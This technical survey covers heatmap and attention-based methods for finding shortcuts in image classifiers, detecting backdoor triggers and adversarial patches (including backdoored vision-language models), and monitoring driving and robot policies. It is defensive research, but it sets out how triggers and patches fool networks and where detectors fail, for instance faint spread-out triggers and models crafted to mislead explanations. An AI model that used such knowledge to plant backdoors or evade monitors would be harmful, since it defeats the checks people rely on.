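In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) tested Grad-CAM on ResNet-50 networks trained to detect an enlarged heart in chest X-rays. They planted a signal (a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a slanted dark area) in 0% to 100% of the positive images. They evaluated the heatmaps only on images where adding or removing the signal changed the prediction, so the network was certainly responding to it.

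One measure was the share of altered pixels in the hottest 10% of the map. The other was the correlation between the maps with and without the signal, which should be low because the prediction had changed. Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation did poorly. SHAP was the best of the methods that work on an existing network, although it had trouble with the bright lines. Attri-Net, a network designed to produce its own explanations, had the best balance overall.

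Sun and colleagues therefore recommend SHAP for finding shortcuts in an ordinary network such as a ResNet. However, Grad-CAM has difficulty scoring well on the first measure. On a 7 by 7 grid, the hottest 10% is about five cells, while a line from top to bottom crosses seven, so Grad-CAM could find part of the line and still get a low score. Low scores on the tag would be harder to explain this way because the tag is small, and the planted watermarks in Rattenberry's chest X-rays led to similar failures.

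### Shortcuts without a location

Some shortcuts affect the whole image. *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) found that a fracture detector relied on the type of scanner, according to Adebayo and colleagues. A scanner can change the contrast or noise everywhere in an image, so a heatmap has no object to mark.

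A small calculation shows how such a shortcut can disappear from the picture. Suppose the evidence from the object contributes 3, 0, 0 and 1 to the four cells of a class activation map, and the scanner contributes 2 to every cell:

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\2&2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}5&2\\2&3\end{pmatrix}.$$

The scanner accounts for 8 of the 12 units of evidence. But if the program subtracts the lowest value before rescaling, the displayed map looks exactly as it would without the scanner. If the program only divides by the maximum, the object still looks most important, and the background is faintly coloured.

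Zech and colleagues faced this problem when they made heatmaps for the hospital classifier. So many regions helped the classifier identify the hospital that the researchers had to subtract each map's average to make the metal token stand out. The resulting maps highlighted the token but hid the evidence spread across the rest of the image.

A shortcut can also look like proper attention. If a scanner leaves a distinctive texture, the network may detect it most easily in the lungs, and the heat will then appear in the right place. The background blur had a definite location, but it was a lack of detail rather than a recognisable object, so heat there could mean that the network was using the blur, the scenery or both.

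Engineers can test for these shortcuts without heatmaps. If they know which scanner or hospital each image came from, they can measure accuracy separately for each one and train a second network to predict the source from the image. They can also blur the background or change the contrast and count how many predictions change. Adebayo and colleagues verified their shortcut models this way, and it worked for both the blur shortcut and the tag shortcut.

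### Grouping many maps

Viewing maps one at a time makes it easy to miss a shortcut that appears in only some images. Suppose a tag determines the prediction in 10 of 100 images of a class. Someone who looks at ten random maps from that class has about a one in three chance of seeing none of those cases, and if they see only one, they may dismiss it as noise.

Averaging all the maps does not solve this. Suppose 90 maps have nearly all their heat on the object and the 10 others have nearly all of it on a tag in the bottom-right corner:

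$$p_{\text{object}}=\begin{pmatrix}0.9&0.1\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad p_{\text{tag}}=\begin{pmatrix}0.1&0\\0&0.9\end{pmatrix},\qquad \text{average}=\begin{pmatrix}0.82&0.09\\0&0.09\end{pmatrix}.$$

The tag has only 9% of the heat in the average map, the same as the harmless cell beside the object. But the two kinds of map are 0.9 apart out of a possible 1, measured the same way as the distance from a reference map. A clustering program, which groups similar items, would easily separate them.

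To group maps, an engineer computes a heatmap for the predicted class of every image, normalises the maps and clusters them within each class. The engineer then looks at the average map and several original images from each group. Lapuschkin and colleagues used this approach in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors* (2019) and found a classifier that recognised many horse photographs by a source tag printed on them. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) uses interpretability methods to find spurious behaviour in medical models and the data associated with it.

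Grouping shows how common a pattern is and which images share it. The engineer can then check whether a group comes mainly from one hospital, scanner or photographer. This can suggest a shortcut nobody had thought of, but a person still has to decide whether the pattern is a fault.

Comparing maps cell by cell works best when the shortcut, such as a corner tag, is always in the same place. If its position varies, the engineer can cut out the hottest region of each image and group the cut-outs by appearance. This grouping depends on separating the shortcut from its surroundings. Adebayo and colleagues tried the segmentation step of ACE, a method that divides images into pieces and clusters them. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and did not work for the stripes or the blur.

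A shortcut present in every image of a class, like the snow behind the wolves, will not form a separate group. The engineer will notice it only by checking where the heat falls across the whole class. Grouping Eigen-CAM maps is less informative than grouping Grad-CAM maps, because Eigen-CAM groups need not reflect the network's decisions.

After finding a suspicious group, the engineer can test all its images together. If the suspected shortcut is a tag, the engineer can remove it from those images, add it to images of other classes and check whether far more predictions change than with random patches of the same size.

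## Looking for backdoor triggers and adversarial patches

A backdoor trigger works like a shortcut, except that an attacker chose it and ordinary test images do not contain it. Grouping the heatmaps of a test set therefore can't reveal it. Engineers have to check each image as it arrives, or look for side effects of tampering with the model when it processes ordinary images. For an adversarial patch, they can only check incoming images, because the attacker has not altered the model.

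### Why an attack concentrates heat

Many attacks use a pattern that covers one small part of the picture and works on almost any image. Such a pattern has to outweigh everything else in the picture. Suppose the cells of the class activation map for "dog" add up to 4, and an attacker who wants the answer "toaster" controls only the bottom-left cell. If nothing else in the picture looks like a toaster, that cell has to contribute more than 4:

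$$M_{\text{dog}}=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad M_{\text{toaster}}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\5&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

All the heat for "toaster" is now in the cell containing the attacker's pattern. A real toaster at the edge of a photograph, or any other small object that the network correctly recognises, could produce the same map. Pasting the region into another picture, such as one of a large dog, helps distinguish the two cases. If the region shows a real toaster, the network will usually predict "dog", but an attacker's pattern must make it predict "toaster" again for the attack to work.

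This reasoning does not apply to triggers that spread faintly over the whole image. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) rates these blended or invisible triggers as much harder to detect than compact patches.

### Whether the heat lands on the trigger

Even when a trigger is compact, a heatmap helps find it only if it highlights the pixels that caused the prediction. Lin, Lee and Celik (2020), in *What Do You See?*, tested whether heatmaps do this on 36 classifiers in which they had planted backdoors, so they knew what caused each wrong prediction. They drew a box around the most highlighted region of each map and measured the box's intersection over union with the trigger. They also replaced the pixels inside the box with those of the original image and counted how often the correct prediction returned.

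On VGG-16, with square triggers 20 to 60 pixels wide, the average overlap between Grad-CAM's box and the trigger was only 0.17 to 0.42. Replacing the pixels in the box corrected 13% to 63% of the images. Grad-CAM did better on ResNet-50 with larger triggers in the corner, where the overlap was 0.59 at 40 pixels and 0.74 at 60. For the 20-pixel trigger, the overlap was 0.16, but replacing the box corrected every image because the box, though far too large, covered enough of the trigger to disable it.

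Gradient averaging may explain part of the difference, because it can cause errors in VGG-16 but not at the last layer of a standard ResNet. If a Grad-CAM map from a VGG-style network shows nothing suspicious, a HiResCAM map of the same prediction is a sensible second check.

Other heatmap methods also have trouble with triggers. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) compared a range of them on 100 images with trigger patches, and only occlusion consistently beat an edge detector. *MISA* (2021), which proposes a competing detector, reports that switching to coarse Grad-CAM maps substantially lowered its detection rate.

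The heat can also be scattered instead of forming one spot. In examples from *Beyond Small Patches* (2026), images with one or more triggers had heat that was either concentrated or scattered around the patches. After the researchers removed the trigger, the heat returned to the traffic sign or fish in the picture. A detector that flags only a single compact hot spot could miss some of these attacks.

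### SentiNet

Chou and colleagues designed SentiNet to work without any examples of attacks. It uses Grad-CAM to find candidate regions and then tests their effect on other images.

The program first looks for other classes that might be in the picture. It cuts the image into segments, runs the network on each one and keeps the two classes predicted with the most confidence, excluding the original prediction. The network may identify the picture's true class from a segment that doesn't contain the trigger.

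The program then computes a Grad-CAM map for the original prediction and makes a mask from every region whose value is at least 15% of the map's maximum. This threshold is low, so the mask often includes harmless objects. To remove them, the program makes a mask for each of the two other classes and subtracts it from the first. In the face-recognition example, the heat covered both the trigger and the person's face. The mask for the person's true identity covers the face, so subtracting it leaves the trigger.

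The program also keeps the original mask, which gives it three candidate regions. Eigen-CAM would not work here because its map is the same for every class, so the subtraction would leave nothing.

Next, the program pastes each candidate region onto 100 clean images and counts how many of them the network now assigns to the original prediction. A large region can disrupt the network just by hiding what is underneath, so as a control, the program also fills the region with an inert pattern, such as random noise, pastes it onto the same images and records the network's average confidence.

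An attack should fool the model on many images, but the model's confidence should stay high when the same region is filled with noise. A small harmless object fools the model on few images. A large one may fool it on more, but filling its region with noise also lowers the model's confidence.

Each region therefore has two numbers, which the program can plot as a point. To set the boundary, it takes the highest point from clean images in each interval along the horizontal axis and fits a curve to these points. It raises an alarm when a new point lies farther outside the curve than the average distance of the clean points that lie outside it. This method requires only clean data, but unlike a conformal threshold, it does not fix the false-alarm rate in advance.

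| Network and task | Attack | Attacks detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, face recognition | Backdoor trigger | 99.2% | 0.3% |
| Faster R-CNN, road signs | Backdoor trigger | 85.0% | 13.1% |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | Digital patch | 98.5% | 4.8% |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | Two digital patches | 99.2% | 4.8% |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | Printed patch | 93.7% | 9.8% |

The detection rates count only attacks that fooled the network. In the face-recognition test, for example, 368 of 400 attacks succeeded and SentiNet caught 365 of them. This high rate is compatible with the poor overlaps Lin and colleagues found on VGG-16. SentiNet's region only has to contain enough of the trigger to fool the network when placed on other images, whereas the overlap score also falls when the region is too large.

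To test the printed patch, Chou and colleagues filmed a banana with and without the patch beside it. The patch fooled the unprotected network in all 541 frames where it appeared. Frames from one video are weaker evidence than separate photographs, but errors in single frames matter less in a video. With a majority vote over every ten frames, SentiNet was correct throughout.

SentiNet performed worst on stop signs with a yellow flower as the trigger, catching 114 of 134 successful attacks and raising false alarms on 19 of 145 clean signs. Chou and colleagues think the likely cause was a coarse heatmap. The layer they used in Faster R-CNN has a 12 by 12 grid, compared with 16 by 16 in the face-recognition network, so the masks probably included unrelated parts of the sign. However, the difference in grid size is modest, and gradient averaging may also have made the heatmap highlight the wrong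 areas.

SentiNet is slow, taking about 4.9 seconds in total. Finding the segments took 2 seconds, the Grad-CAM step 0.4 seconds and the test images about 2.5 seconds. Chou and colleagues estimate that more efficient software would reduce the total to 2.5 seconds, assuming that the test images then take at most 0.1 seconds. That assumption seems optimistic, since the network must run 600 times if three regions are each pasted onto 100 images, once with their own content and once with noise. SentiNet is therefore easier to use as a second test on images that a faster method has flagged.

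The pasting test also depends on the attack working on almost any image. A trigger that works only on certain classes would fool fewer of the 100 test images and could stay below the boundary.

### Removing the hot region

*Februus* (Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2019) is designed for systems such as self-driving cars, which can't simply reject a suspicious image. It treats every image as if it might contain a trigger. It computes a Grad-CAM map for the predicted class, covers the hottest region with a neutral colour, fills the gap with a plausible background and classifies the repaired image.

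The filling comes from a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Doan and colleagues trained it on unlabelled pictures with randomly placed grey masks. Covering the hot region without filling it in lowered accuracy by as much as 10%.

Februus removes a much smaller part of the map than SentiNet's first mask covers. It removes only cells above a threshold, which was 50% to 80% of the map's maximum, depending on the task. If a map had 3 in one cell and 1 in another, SentiNet's first mask would cover both cells, while Februus would remove only the first. Doan and colleagues set each threshold to remove as much as possible while losing less than 2% accuracy on clean images.

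| Dataset | Attack success before | Attack success after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, small photographs | 100% | 0.25% | 90.79% | 90.18% |
| GTSRB, German road signs | 100% | 0.00% | 96.78% | 95.13% |
| BTSR, Belgian road signs | 100% | 0.12% | 97.04% | 95.60% |
| VGGFace2, faces | 100% | 0.00% | 91.86% | 91.79% |

The small loss of accuracy on clean images means the network could usually still recognise an object after Februus had replaced the hottest part of it. Februus took at most 29.86 milliseconds per image. Doan and colleagues put SentiNet's time at about 23.3 seconds for the same face-recognition task, far longer than SentiNet's developers estimated.

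Images with larger triggers are harder to repair. When a trigger covered a quarter of a road sign, the attack succeeded only 1.93% of the time, but accuracy on the repaired images fell to 80.61%. Februus was also less effective against a trigger that worked only on certain people's faces, reducing the attack's success rate from 97.95% to 15.24%.

*MISA* shows a case where Februus would remove the wrong region. With a threshold of 80%, the hottest part of the Grad-CAM map contained harmless features and missed most of the trigger. Februus has no second test to catch such a mistake.

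Februus also doesn't alert the operator, who might never learn of an attack. Comparing the predictions before and after the repair would be an easy addition. If the prediction changed, the image could go through a slower test such as SentiNet's. The change alone would not prove an attack, since removing part of a real object can also change the prediction.

### Patches that hide people

Some patches make an object detector miss an object rather than mislabel it. *We Can Always Catch You* (Liang, Li and Huang, 2021) studied printed patches that stop YOLO from detecting the person holding them. The patch's pixels often had much higher values on the Grad-CAM map for "person" than the rest of the image, including the actual person, although Liang, Li and Huang had expected the patch to count against that class.

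This happens because YOLO scores an object by multiplying the probability of its class by a separate confidence that the box contains any object. These patches lower the confidence, while the Grad-CAM map explains the class probability. A region can therefore get a high class probability for "person" and still prevent the detector from reporting one. Liang and colleagues suggest that the patch may confuse the detector by creating phantom people in front of the real one, but they don't claim to have proved this.

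Their first defence greys out the 15% of pixels with the highest Grad-CAM values and runs YOLO again. They tested it on 50 images with a patch and 50 without. YOLO alone found the person in every normal image and in none of the patched ones. With the defence, it found the person in 46 of the 50 patched images and still found the person in all 50 normal ones. The defence added about 85 milliseconds per image.

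Removing less than 10% of the pixels left too much of the patch, and removing more than 30% hid too much of the person. Liang and colleagues chose 15% after trying different values on dozens of images, so a different camera or a larger patch might need another setting. An engineer could turn the defence into an alarm by flagging any person whom YOLO finds only after the masking.

The second method, which does not use a heatmap, starts with the small block of the image that looks most like a person and gradually adds neighbouring blocks. If YOLO detects a person in a small region of a normal image, it should still detect them as the region grows. If the detection disappears, the added blocks probably contain a patch.

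This method caught 95 of 100 patched images, half of which Liang and colleagues had made to evade the first defence. It raised no false alarms on 100 normal images, although the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 3%. It also caught all 20 images of people wearing T-shirts with an adversarial print. It took about 1.5 seconds per image, so Liang and colleagues suggest running it on only a sample of frames, or running several copies of the detector in parallel on different regions.

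These results may not carry over to backdoors in object detectors. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on tampered models, warns that triggers in object detection and segmentation usually do not stand out clearly in heatmaps.

### Comparing attention heads

Several recent detectors for transformers use attention weights instead of class activation maps. Each transformer layer has several attention heads, which compute separate attention weights. On a normal image, different heads tend to give weight to different image patches. *DetectViT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that a visible trigger patch draws nearly all heads to the same place, and that a faint trigger spread over the image makes some heads concentrate on a few image patches while others spread their weight widely.

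DetectViT computes one score for each effect. Let $a^{\ell,h}$ be the weights that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ assigns to the image patches when it updates the class token, scaled to add up to 1. The scores are

$$S_{\text{agree}}=\max_\ell\;\operatorname*{mean}_{h<h'}\;\cos\!\big(a^{\ell,h},a^{\ell,h'}\big),\qquad S_{\text{spread}}=\max_\ell\;\operatorname{Var}_h\,H\big(a^{\ell,h}\big).$$

The cosine is 1 when two heads have the same weights and 0 when they share no patches. $H$ is the entropy.

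Suppose two heads have weights (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.7, 0.1) over four patches of a normal image. Their cosine similarity is 0.31, and the variance of their entropies is 0 because the entropies are equal. If a trigger in the last patch changes both heads' weights to (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.7), the cosine similarity rises to 1. If a faint trigger instead makes one head spread its weight evenly and the other put all its weight on one patch, their entropies become 2 bits and 0 bits, and the variance rises to 1.

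DetectViT raises an alarm if either score is more than three standard deviations above its average on a small set of clean images. The set contains 128 images by default, and they don't have to resemble the images the model normally receives.

*BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), an earlier method by the same group, is also based on the idea that a trigger takes over a model's attention. It hides more and more of the image in random order and each time records the embedding, the list of numbers with which the network represents the image, rather than attention weights. The embedding of a normal image changes gradually, while that of an image with a trigger barely changes until enough of the trigger is hidden, and then jumps. The method flags the image if a clustering algorithm divides the embeddings into more than one group.

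BackdoorIDS needs no clean images and also works on convolutional networks. In its own tests, it caught 83% to 97% of the attacked images but also flagged 17% to 28% of the clean ones. The DetectViT study compared the two methods on four attacks against transformers. Three of the attacks use patches, and the fourth, BadVision, uses a faint trigger spread over the image.

| Attack | DetectViT: detected | DetectViT: false alarms | BackdoorIDS: detected | BackdoorIDS: false alarms |
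|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadViT | 100% | 1.58% | 80.79% | 9.73% |
| TrojViT | 90.80% | 5.94% | 5.00% | 10.84% |
| BadCLIP | 100% | 0.17% | 93.24% | 16.88% |
| BadVision | 96.00% | 3.00% | 96.00% | 15.96% |

BackdoorIDS nearly always failed to detect TrojViT because that backdoor is in the classification layer, which comes after the embedding. DetectViT still detected most of these attacks because the trigger patches affected the attention weights. DetectViT needs both of its scores, which are the agreement between attention heads and the variance of the heads' entropy. Agreement detected none of the BadVision attacks, while entropy variance detected 96%.

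The false-alarm rate of 0.17% is a best case. When Huang and colleagues set the thresholds with seven different image collections, the rate for the BadCLIP model ranged from 0.17% to 8.52%. They had expected the three-standard-deviation rule to flag less than 0.15% of clean images. Clean images from the system's own camera would probably give a more reliable threshold.

Unlike a class activation map, DetectViT's signal has no target class and needs no gradients. It takes about 0.01 to 0.02 seconds to compute, nearly all of it for the ordinary run of the model. But it measures how the attention heads relate to each other, not how a region affects the output, so an alarm does not show that the trigger changed the prediction. To check this, an engineer still has to cover the suspicious patches and rerun the model. The method also requires a class token, so it does not apply directly to every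 vision transformer.

### Attention between pictures and text

Large vision-language models answer questions about pictures by processing image and text tokens together. In the middle layers of a normal model, the image usually receives much less attention than the text. *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that triggers reverse this balance. Its method, CleanSight, divides the attention on the image by the attention on the user's prompt, separately for each head in three middle layers. It flags an input if these ratios are too far from those of 200 clean examples.

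CleanSight then blocks the image tokens with the highest attention in later layers, much as Februus removes the hottest region of a picture. On one set of visual questions, this reduced the success of six attacks from nearly 100% to between 0% and 3.14%, with little effect on answers to normal questions. As a control, Zhang and colleagues blocked 90% of the image tokens at random, and the three attacks they checked still succeeded almost every time. The tokens CleanSight selected were therefore important to the attack.

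The method also worked against triggers that covered the whole picture. A class activation map might have no unusual hot spot for these triggers, and it would not show how the model divides its attention between the picture and the text.

### Checking a whole model

The methods so far can raise an alarm only when a trigger or patch appears. Someone who downloads a model would rather know beforehand whether it contains a backdoor. Ge, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EntropyScan*, look for changes that a backdoor causes even on clean images. They take the attention on the image tokens in the first layer of the language model, scale it to add up to 1 and compute a form of entropy:

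$$H_2(p)=1-\sum_j p_j^2.$$

For weights of 0.75 and 0.25 on two tokens, this entropy is 1 − 0.75² − 0.25² = 0.375. As with ordinary entropy, a higher value means more widely spread attention. EntropyScan averages it over heads and output tokens for each of 200 clean images, in both the suspect model and the official version. It flags the suspect model if the two models' values can be distinguished with an area under the ROC curve of at least 0.8.

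In a test with 96 backdoored and 96 clean models, EntropyScan found 97.3% of the backdoors and flagged none of the clean models. Its F1 score, which combines missed backdoors and false alarms, was 98.5%. Each check took about 4.4 seconds. EntropyScan was less sensitive to weak backdoors. In one series, the area under the curve was 1.00 for a backdoor that worked 95% of the time but 0.77, below the threshold, for one that worked 16% of the time.

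Ge and colleagues fine-tuned each clean model with the same settings as its backdoored counterpart, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the difference between them. But a clean model adapted in a very different way might also depart from the official version and raise a false alarm. EntropyScan requires a trusted version of the same model, and it can't show where a trigger would be or what it looks like.

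Lin and colleagues note that a deliberately crafted model can mislead explanation methods, so a normal heatmap does not prove that a model from an untrusted source is safe.

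## Monitoring a model in operation

Unlike an engineer inspecting a test set, a monitor running alongside a car or robot has no labels for the images it receives, and its warnings are useful only if they leave time to react. The normal heatmap also changes during a task, since a robot reaching for a bowl needs different parts of the image than one carrying the bowl to a plate. But the monitor has a sequence of heatmaps, so it can check for changes that no single heatmap would reveal.

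### Warnings before a simulated car leaves the road

Stocco and colleagues' ThirdEye monitors DAVE-2, a network that computes a steering angle from a camera image. An earlier paper, *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019), trained a second network to predict the steering error from heatmaps, which worked better than predicting it from the camera images. That network had to learn from recorded errors, whereas ThirdEye needs only heatmaps from normal driving.

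Stocco and colleagues used SmoothGrad because they considered Grad-CAM unsuitable for networks that output a number instead of a class. Grad-CAM can take a steering angle as its target, but it sets negative values to zero, which would discard the evidence for steering in one direction. It also averages the gradients, which could misplace heat because DAVE-2 has five fully connected layers.

ThirdEye can reduce each map to a number in three ways. The first is the average heat, which should fall when the network finds no clear lane markings. The second is the average change since the previous map. The third is the reconstruction error of an autoencoder, a network that compresses a map and then reconstructs it. This error should be higher for unusual maps because the autoencoder is trained on normal ones.

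The formula for the second score subtracts the maps without taking absolute values. If the heat moves from

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{to}\quad\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&3\end{pmatrix},$$

the differences are −2, 0, 0 and 2, and their average is 0. With absolute values, the average would be 1. Anyone copying this score should therefore check which version the software computes. Eigen-CAM maps would add another problem, because an arbitrary change of sign between two frames would look like a sudden shift of attention.

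ThirdEye groups the scores into windows of about a second and keeps the highest or the average score in each. It fits a gamma distribution to the scores from normal driving and sets the alarm threshold at the distribution's 95th percentile. With one-second windows, the resulting 5% false-alarm rate per window means about three false alarms per minute of normal driving.

The test used 349 failures in a driving simulator. About a third came from bad weather or darkness, and the rest from 20 deliberately faulty versions of DAVE-2. The monitor had to raise an alarm in a window one, two or three seconds before the car left the road. Stocco and colleagues measured recall $R$, the share of failures caught, and precision $P$, the share of alarms that were real. They combined the two in a score that favours recall:

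$$F_3=\frac{10PR}{9P+R}.$$

A monitor that catches every failure scores 91% even if half its alarms are false, while one that catches half the failures with no false alarms scores only 53%.

Using the highest change score in each window, ThirdEye had a recall of 99%, a precision of 44% and an $F_3$ of 85%. SelfOracle, which applies an autoencoder to the camera images, had a recall of 86%, a precision of 31% and an $F_3$ of 57%. In one example, a faulty network drove the car straight on at a bend. ThirdEye's score rose a few seconds earlier, while SelfOracle reacted only once the car was off the road and the view had become unfamiliar.

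### The cost of a map for every frame

In *MARMOT*, Ayerdi, Iriarte and colleagues (2023) object that ThirdEye must run the network several times for each map, which may be too much for the small computers in vehicles. ThirdEye makes each SmoothGrad map from 20 noisy copies of the image, and Grad-CAM would avoid most of this computation.

MARMOT, an alternative method, requires one extra run of the network and no heatmap. It alters the camera image in a way that should have a known effect on the output. If it mirrors the image, for example, the steering angle should change sign. If the network steers 5 degrees to the right on the original and 1 degree to the left on the mirrored copy, MARMOT measures an inconsistency of 4 degrees. On a small physical car, it identified up to 65% of anomalies with external causes, such as fog, and all of those caused by faulty networks. In simulation, the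 best figures were 54% and 88%, respectively.

Two of ThirdEye's developers later helped measure its computing requirements and compare it with simpler monitors. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) tested ensembles, which are several copies of the driving network trained from different random starting weights. The monitor raises an alarm when the copies disagree about the steering angle. The paper also tested Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one network repeatedly with random parts switched off and measures how much its outputs vary. The table gives the $F_3$ scores in per cent, averaged over the three warning times.

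| Monitor | Extreme weather and darkness | Moderate weather | Faulty networks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThirdEye | 66 | 47 | 84 | 66 |
| SelfOracle | 92 | 76 | 57 | 75 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 32 runs | 71 | 67 | 90 | 76 |
| Ensemble of 5 | 87 | 89 | 93 | 90 |
| Ensemble of 50 | 100 | 90 | 93 | 94 |

An ensemble of five took 2.5 milliseconds per image on an ordinary processor, and one of 50 took 17.7. ThirdEye was 105 times slower than the ensembles. If that comparison is with the ensemble of five, ThirdEye took about a quarter of a second per map, during which a car at 30 miles per hour travels 3.5 metres.

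ThirdEye and SelfOracle ranked in opposite orders in the two studies. SelfOracle's score in extreme conditions rose from 33% to 92% after Grewal and colleagues matched the windows to each recording's frame rate and let each monitor use its best threshold. Such large changes make the exact scores hard to trust, although the ensembles scored far higher than ThirdEye in all three settings.

The result for faulty networks also needs careful interpretation, because ThirdEye used the faulty network's own maps, while the ensembles apparently consisted of sound networks that scored images recorded as the faulty network drove. The ensembles could therefore flag the car's odd position without detecting anything about the fault.

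### Following a robot through a task

OGAM, which Darwish and colleagues published in October 2026, directly addresses the changing phases of a task. It monitors robot policies, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They tested it with four policies on ten tasks in a simulated kitchen, such as putting a bowl on a plate, with a 20-second limit per attempt.

Each time the policy chooses an action, OGAM computes a gradient-weighted attention map, scales it to add up to 1 and measures how much heat falls on each object. If $a_p$ is the heat on patch $p$ and $c_{p,o}$ is the fraction of that patch covered by object $o$, the object's share is

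$$s_o=\sum_p a_p\,c_{p,o}.$$

These shares are hard to compare between tasks because the objects differ. OGAM therefore groups them by role: the objects named in the instruction, the other object with the most heat, all remaining objects, and the robot's gripper. It takes the square root of each share so that one large value does not dominate.

Suppose the instruction is to put the bowl on the plate. The bowl and plate together have 36% of the heat, the stove 9%, the other objects 4% and the gripper 25%, with the rest on the background. The four numbers are the square roots of these shares: 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. If the named objects and the stove swap shares, the first two numbers become 0.3 and 0.6. This change would mean the same thing in a task with a wine bottle and a rack.

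OGAM compares the resulting sequence with one from a successful attempt at the task. Comparing them moment by moment would penalise a robot for being slow. Suppose the share on the named objects is 0.2, 0.8 and 0.4 in the reference run, and 0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.4 in a slower but otherwise identical run. The first three differences are 0, 0.6 and 0.4, even though the slower run is not abnormal.

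Dynamic time warping solves this by letting one moment in either run match several consecutive moments in the other, in the original order. If $c(i,j)$ is the sum of the absolute differences between the four role values at moment $i$ of the new run and moment $j$ of the reference, the lowest total cost of matching the runs up to those moments is

$$D(i,j)=c(i,j)+\min\{D(i-1,j),\;D(i,j-1),\;D(i-1,j-1)\}.$$

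In the example, the cost is 0 because each repeated value matches the same reference value.

The monitor computes two scores from this table. After $k$ moments, with a reference run of length $M$, they are

$$\text{track}(k)=\min_{j}\frac{D(k,j)}{k+j},\qquad \text{comp}(k)=\min_{i\le k}\frac{D(i,M)}{i+M}.$$

The track score compares the run so far with the best-matching opening part of the reference, and it rises when the robot turns to the wrong object. The completion score measures whether the whole sequence has appeared yet, and it is 0 for a finished run. If a robot stalls with values of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, its track score is 0, since it might only be waiting, but its completion score is 0.13.

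OGAM compares each score with those from successful runs of the same task at the same moment, subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation. It ignores the first two seconds, while attention settles, and then stops the robot if either score stays above a threshold for three seconds. It therefore cannot stop the robot in time to prevent an accident in the first five seconds.

OGAM sets its threshold using only successful runs, as the conformal method for single images does. For each successful run, it finds the lowest threshold that would have let the run finish, then sorts these values. For the policy with 63 successes, it uses the 61st smallest. The 5% target covers both scores over an entire run, so it is much stricter than ThirdEye's 5% per window. Darwish and colleagues do not claim a guaranteed rate, because they also compute the averages and standard deviations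 from the same successful runs.

### Which failures OGAM stopped

Darwish and colleagues reworded each of the ten instructions in 13 ways. All four policies had succeeded with the original wording, but they failed on 8% to 52% of the reworded instructions.

| Policy | Failures stopped | Successful runs stopped | Median stopping time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 58 of 67 (87%) | 3 of 63 (4.8%) | 10.3 s |
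| OpenVLA-OFT | 13 of 15 (87%) | 5 of 115 (4.3%) | 9.6 s |
| UniVLA | 24 of 25 (96%) | 3 of 105 (2.9%) | 11.5 s |
| π0.5 | 11 of 11 (100%) | 5 of 119 (4.2%) | 5.0 s |

Three of the policies failed rarely, so their detection rates are uncertain. A monitor that catches 76% of failures would still catch 11 out of 11 about one time in 20.

In most of the failures the monitor missed, the heat was on the right object but the robot made a physical error, for example by failing to grasp it. The monitor also stopped some runs that would have succeeded, because the heat moved from the gripper to the target about a second sooner than in the reference.

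The comparison with a reference run was essential. When the monitor used only the share of heat on the named objects, with the same stopping rule, it caught 51%, 53%, 40% and 82% of the failures on the four policies. A low share that is normal in one phase can be a sign of failure in another. Removing the time warping from the full method reduced detection to 60% of failures on UniVLA.

The simulator supplied the exact outlines of objects, which a real robot would also have to find. When image-segmentation models outlined the objects and the simulator still outlined the gripper, detection fell by at most five percentage points. When the segmentation models had to track the gripper too, detection on OpenVLA fell to 76%.

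New tasks are harder to monitor because OGAM needs a successful run for comparison. It can use one with the same action and similar objects, but the detection rates in the table all come from rewordings of known tasks. Darwish and colleagues generated 87 new instructions, 24 of which they considered feasible, but none of the policies completed any of them. Without successful runs, they could not test whether the monitor would wrongly stop a robot doing a new task.

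### Whether maps add to simpler signals

A robot's actions can be read without gradients or object outlines. Darwish and colleagues applied the same time warping and stopping rule to the actions and also compared several other signals. They kept false stops at 3% to 5%.

| Signal | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | UniVLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full heatmap monitor | 87% | 87% | 96% | 100% |
| Robot's actions | 72% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
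| Consistency of successive action plans | – | 93% | 88% | 82% |
| Policy's uncertainty | 15% | – | 60% | 91% |
| Classifier on internal features, trained on failures | 73% | 100% | 80% | 82% |

The heatmaps have the best worst case, but their advantage over the actions comes almost entirely from OpenVLA, where they detected about ten more failures. They detected one more on OpenVLA-OFT, one fewer on UniVLA, and the same number on π0.5. Darwish and colleagues do not report a monitor that uses both, so it is unclear how much adding the heatmaps to the actions would help.

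*Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) uses two driving networks to compare monitors that read a network's internal features with monitors that use information available outside it. The paper evaluates each monitor by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen normal case.

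The first network, LaneSegNet, maps the lanes around the car. A case counted as a failure if the mapped lanes were off by more than half a metre on average. The best monitor of internal features scored 0.780, and a monitor that used only the finished map scored 0.825. Adding the internal features to the second monitor changed its score by −0.014 (95% interval −0.035 to 0.008), so there was no sign of a benefit.

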